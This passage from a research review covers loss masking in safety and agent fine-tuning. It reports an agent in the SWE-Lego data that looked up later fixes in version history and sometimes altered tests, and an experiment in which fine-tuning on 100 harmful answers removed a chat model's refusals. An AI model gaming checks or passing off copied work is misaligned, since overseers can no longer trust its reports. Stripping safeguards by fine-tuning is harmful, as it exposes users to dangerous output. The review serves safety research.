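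Two other results suggest that methods besides masking can also make safety training reach further into an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of direct preference optimisation suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. Inserting the markers that normally open an assistant turn made these signs easiest to detect. If so, the model already recognises that it is writing something harmful, and training mainly has to connect that recognition to a refusal.

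### Mistakes in reasoning data

Reasoning data raise a similar question, since a model that learns to correct mistakes has to read some. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the mistakes need to be masked. They used a program to generate school-style maths problems whose solutions work out one quantity per sentence. Before each correct sentence, with a set probability, they inserted the beginning of a wrong one, naming a quantity that could not yet be worked out, and then a special marker meaning "go back". They pretrained models from scratch on the same number of tokens at each error rate, either keeping or masking the loss on the wrong steps.

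| Chance of inserting a mistake before each step | Average accuracy, loss on mistakes | Average accuracy, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | not applicable |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Training on mistakes raised accuracy a good deal, and masking them made almost no difference to that gain. On one set of hard problems, accuracy rose from 78.3% without mistakes to 94.5% at the highest error rate, or 93.2% with masking. At that error rate, the models backtracked two to four times per problem on average without masking, and less often with it.

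Masking mistakes can leave a model's answers unchanged because the mistakes are spread over many different wrong steps. Suppose that 2 possible next steps are correct and 8 are wrong, and that half the training examples insert a mistake at that point. A model trained on everything gives each correct step a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one only about 0.06. When it favours its most likely words, as models usually do on maths, it picks a correct step. A mask would raise each correct step to 0.5, which makes no difference if the model was already going to choose one of them.

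Harmful text is often less spread out than this, because many harmful answers open with the same few words of agreement. A model trained on them may well come to prefer that opening to any single refusal. Also, a mistake in a maths solution wastes only a few tokens if the next line corrects it, but a user will have read a dangerous instruction before the model retracts it. So the result is a poor reason to leave harmful spans unmasked.

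Ye and colleagues also tried teaching a model to correct mistakes after pretraining, by fine-tuning one that had seen only error-free solutions. Training a small add-on to the weights worked less well than pretraining on the mistakes, with or without the mask. Full fine-tuning worked, but needed about as much text as pretraining. Detecting mistakes was much easier than correcting them, and a very small adjustment to the model was enough to reach 99% accuracy.

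This seems to conflict with the refusal experiment, where 256 examples were enough. The reason may be that a chat model already knows how to refuse and only has to learn to do so in a new place, whereas correcting a maths step requires finding a different one. If that's right, fine-tuning on masked mistakes works best when the model can already make the correction. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of mask in fine-tuning, excluding a wrong first answer from the loss while the model learns to criticise and revise it.

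### Wrong steps in agent transcripts

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through tools, such as a search engine or a command line. In its transcript, the model's reasoning and actions alternate with the results the tools return. The usual rule, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, is to train only on tokens the model chose. The loss includes the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, but not tool results or retrieved passages. *WebDancer* (2025) follows this rule for an agent that searches the web, and averages the loss over the unmasked tokens only.

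This mask already covers some harmful text. If an agent opens an abusive web page in a training transcript, the model isn't trained to write that page. But the loss still applies to what the agent does next, so if the page contains a malicious instruction and the agent obeys it, training reinforces that behavior.

The model's own steps can be wrong too, and two groups have tried masking them. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on simulated housework, shopping and science experiments. As a partly trained agent worked, a larger model flagged its wrong steps and supplied a reflection and a correction. The researchers kept 708 transcripts that ended in success, masked the flagged steps and trained on the rest. The table shows average reward, where 1 is complete success.

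| Test | Wrong steps masked | Wrong steps kept in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.618 | 0.595 |
| Housework, familiar settings | 0.716 | 0.816 |
| Housework, new settings | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| Science, familiar settings | 0.664 | 0.620 |
| Science, new settings | 0.660 | 0.576 |

The reported averages are 0.672 with the mask and 0.665 without it. Leaving out the corrected transcripts gave 0.624, so most of the benefit came from including mistakes with their corrections, as in the maths experiments. The researchers suggest that the housework tasks tolerate wrong actions better, but the differences on single tests are hard to interpret because there were 140 familiar housework tasks and no repeated runs.

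Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a larger and more consistent result in *SWE-Lego*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 18,000 transcripts of a stronger agent fixing software bugs, and masked the agent's steps that caused the terminal to return an error message. In half the runs, they also ordered the training examples from easy to hard. The table gives the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

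| Model and order of examples | Wrong steps masked | Wrong steps kept in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, easy to hard | 42.2% | 40.2% |
| 8 billion parameters, no ordering | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| 32 billion parameters, easy to hard | 52.6% | 50.4% |
| 32 billion parameters, no ordering | 51.8% | 48.8% |

A gain of 2 or 3 points could be chance in any one row, but it appeared in all four. Choosing which errors to mask takes some care, because an agent that correctly runs a test to reproduce a bug also gets an error message. The method section exempts such errors from the mask, although the introduction lists failing tests among the errors to be masked.

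### Unsafe steps

Error messages would be a poor guide to unsafe steps, because a command that deletes a log the agent should have kept, or reads a password file, runs without error. Tao and colleagues found a mild case of misconduct in their own data. The agent that produced their transcripts sometimes searched a project's version history for the later change that fixed the bug, so they removed the later history. Discarding low-quality transcripts, such as those where the agent had altered the tests, raised the share of issues solved from 40.4% to 41.0%.

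Masking the search would probably have worked worse. The model would still have been trained to produce the next steps, in which the agent writes the fix it has just looked up, so it would have learned to present a copied answer as its own work. The same problem arose with masked stories about misaligned AI, where the model was still trained to produce the false report after the hidden failure.

For unsafe steps, the closest design to masking changes what comes after them. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes using an agent's history up to the user's final message as context and training on a checked, safe next action. The harmful purpose may be spread over several messages that are each harmless alone, so such a transcript would have few harmful steps to mask. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) judges whole transcripts of agents that operate a computer. A detector checks for forbidden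 events after every action, and a single one makes the whole transcript count as unsafe. Since the detector already identifies the step, masking only that step would be easy to try. But results on masking unsafe steps seem scarce, and the two experiments above concern incompetence, not misconduct.

### An ability the model already has

Pretraining has usually taught the model to write harmful text before fine-tuning starts, and masking does little to remove that ability. Qi and colleagues show how little fine-tuning it can take to bring the ability out. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers with an ordinary loss, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The model trained to refuse after harmful openings was still vulnerable to such fine-tuning.

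A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can use a softer kind of mask, because it controls the loss. Qi and colleagues multiplied the gradient at each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y_t)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is at position $t$. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the tuned model comes to favour a token more than the original did. Once a token is about seven times as likely as before, the weight is 0.04 if $\beta_t$ is 2, and 0.90 if it is 0.1. They used 2 for the second to fifth tokens of an answer, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the rest, so training could change the start of an answer only a little.

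After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful answers with this loss, the model complied with 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. Fine-tuning on useful data gave 37.4% accuracy on maths problems, compared with 41.7% under the ordinary loss, while the score on a summarising task was less than 2 points lower. The method protects a model only when its owner runs the training, since anyone with the weights can use the ordinary loss.

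Fine-tuning has one clear advantage over pretraining, because turn boundaries show exactly who wrote each token. Web text, such as a forum thread, has no markers showing which speaker the model should learn from. With turn boundaries, a developer can mask every user message and tool result without relying on a classifier that might miss some. But the boundaries don't show whether the text is harmful. Qi and colleagues knew where the harm was because they had assembled the examples themselves. In logs of real conversations, a developer would still need a classifier to find the assistant's harmful replies. Masking those replies would also keep the model from learning anything useful in them, which is one reason to use inoculation prompting instead.
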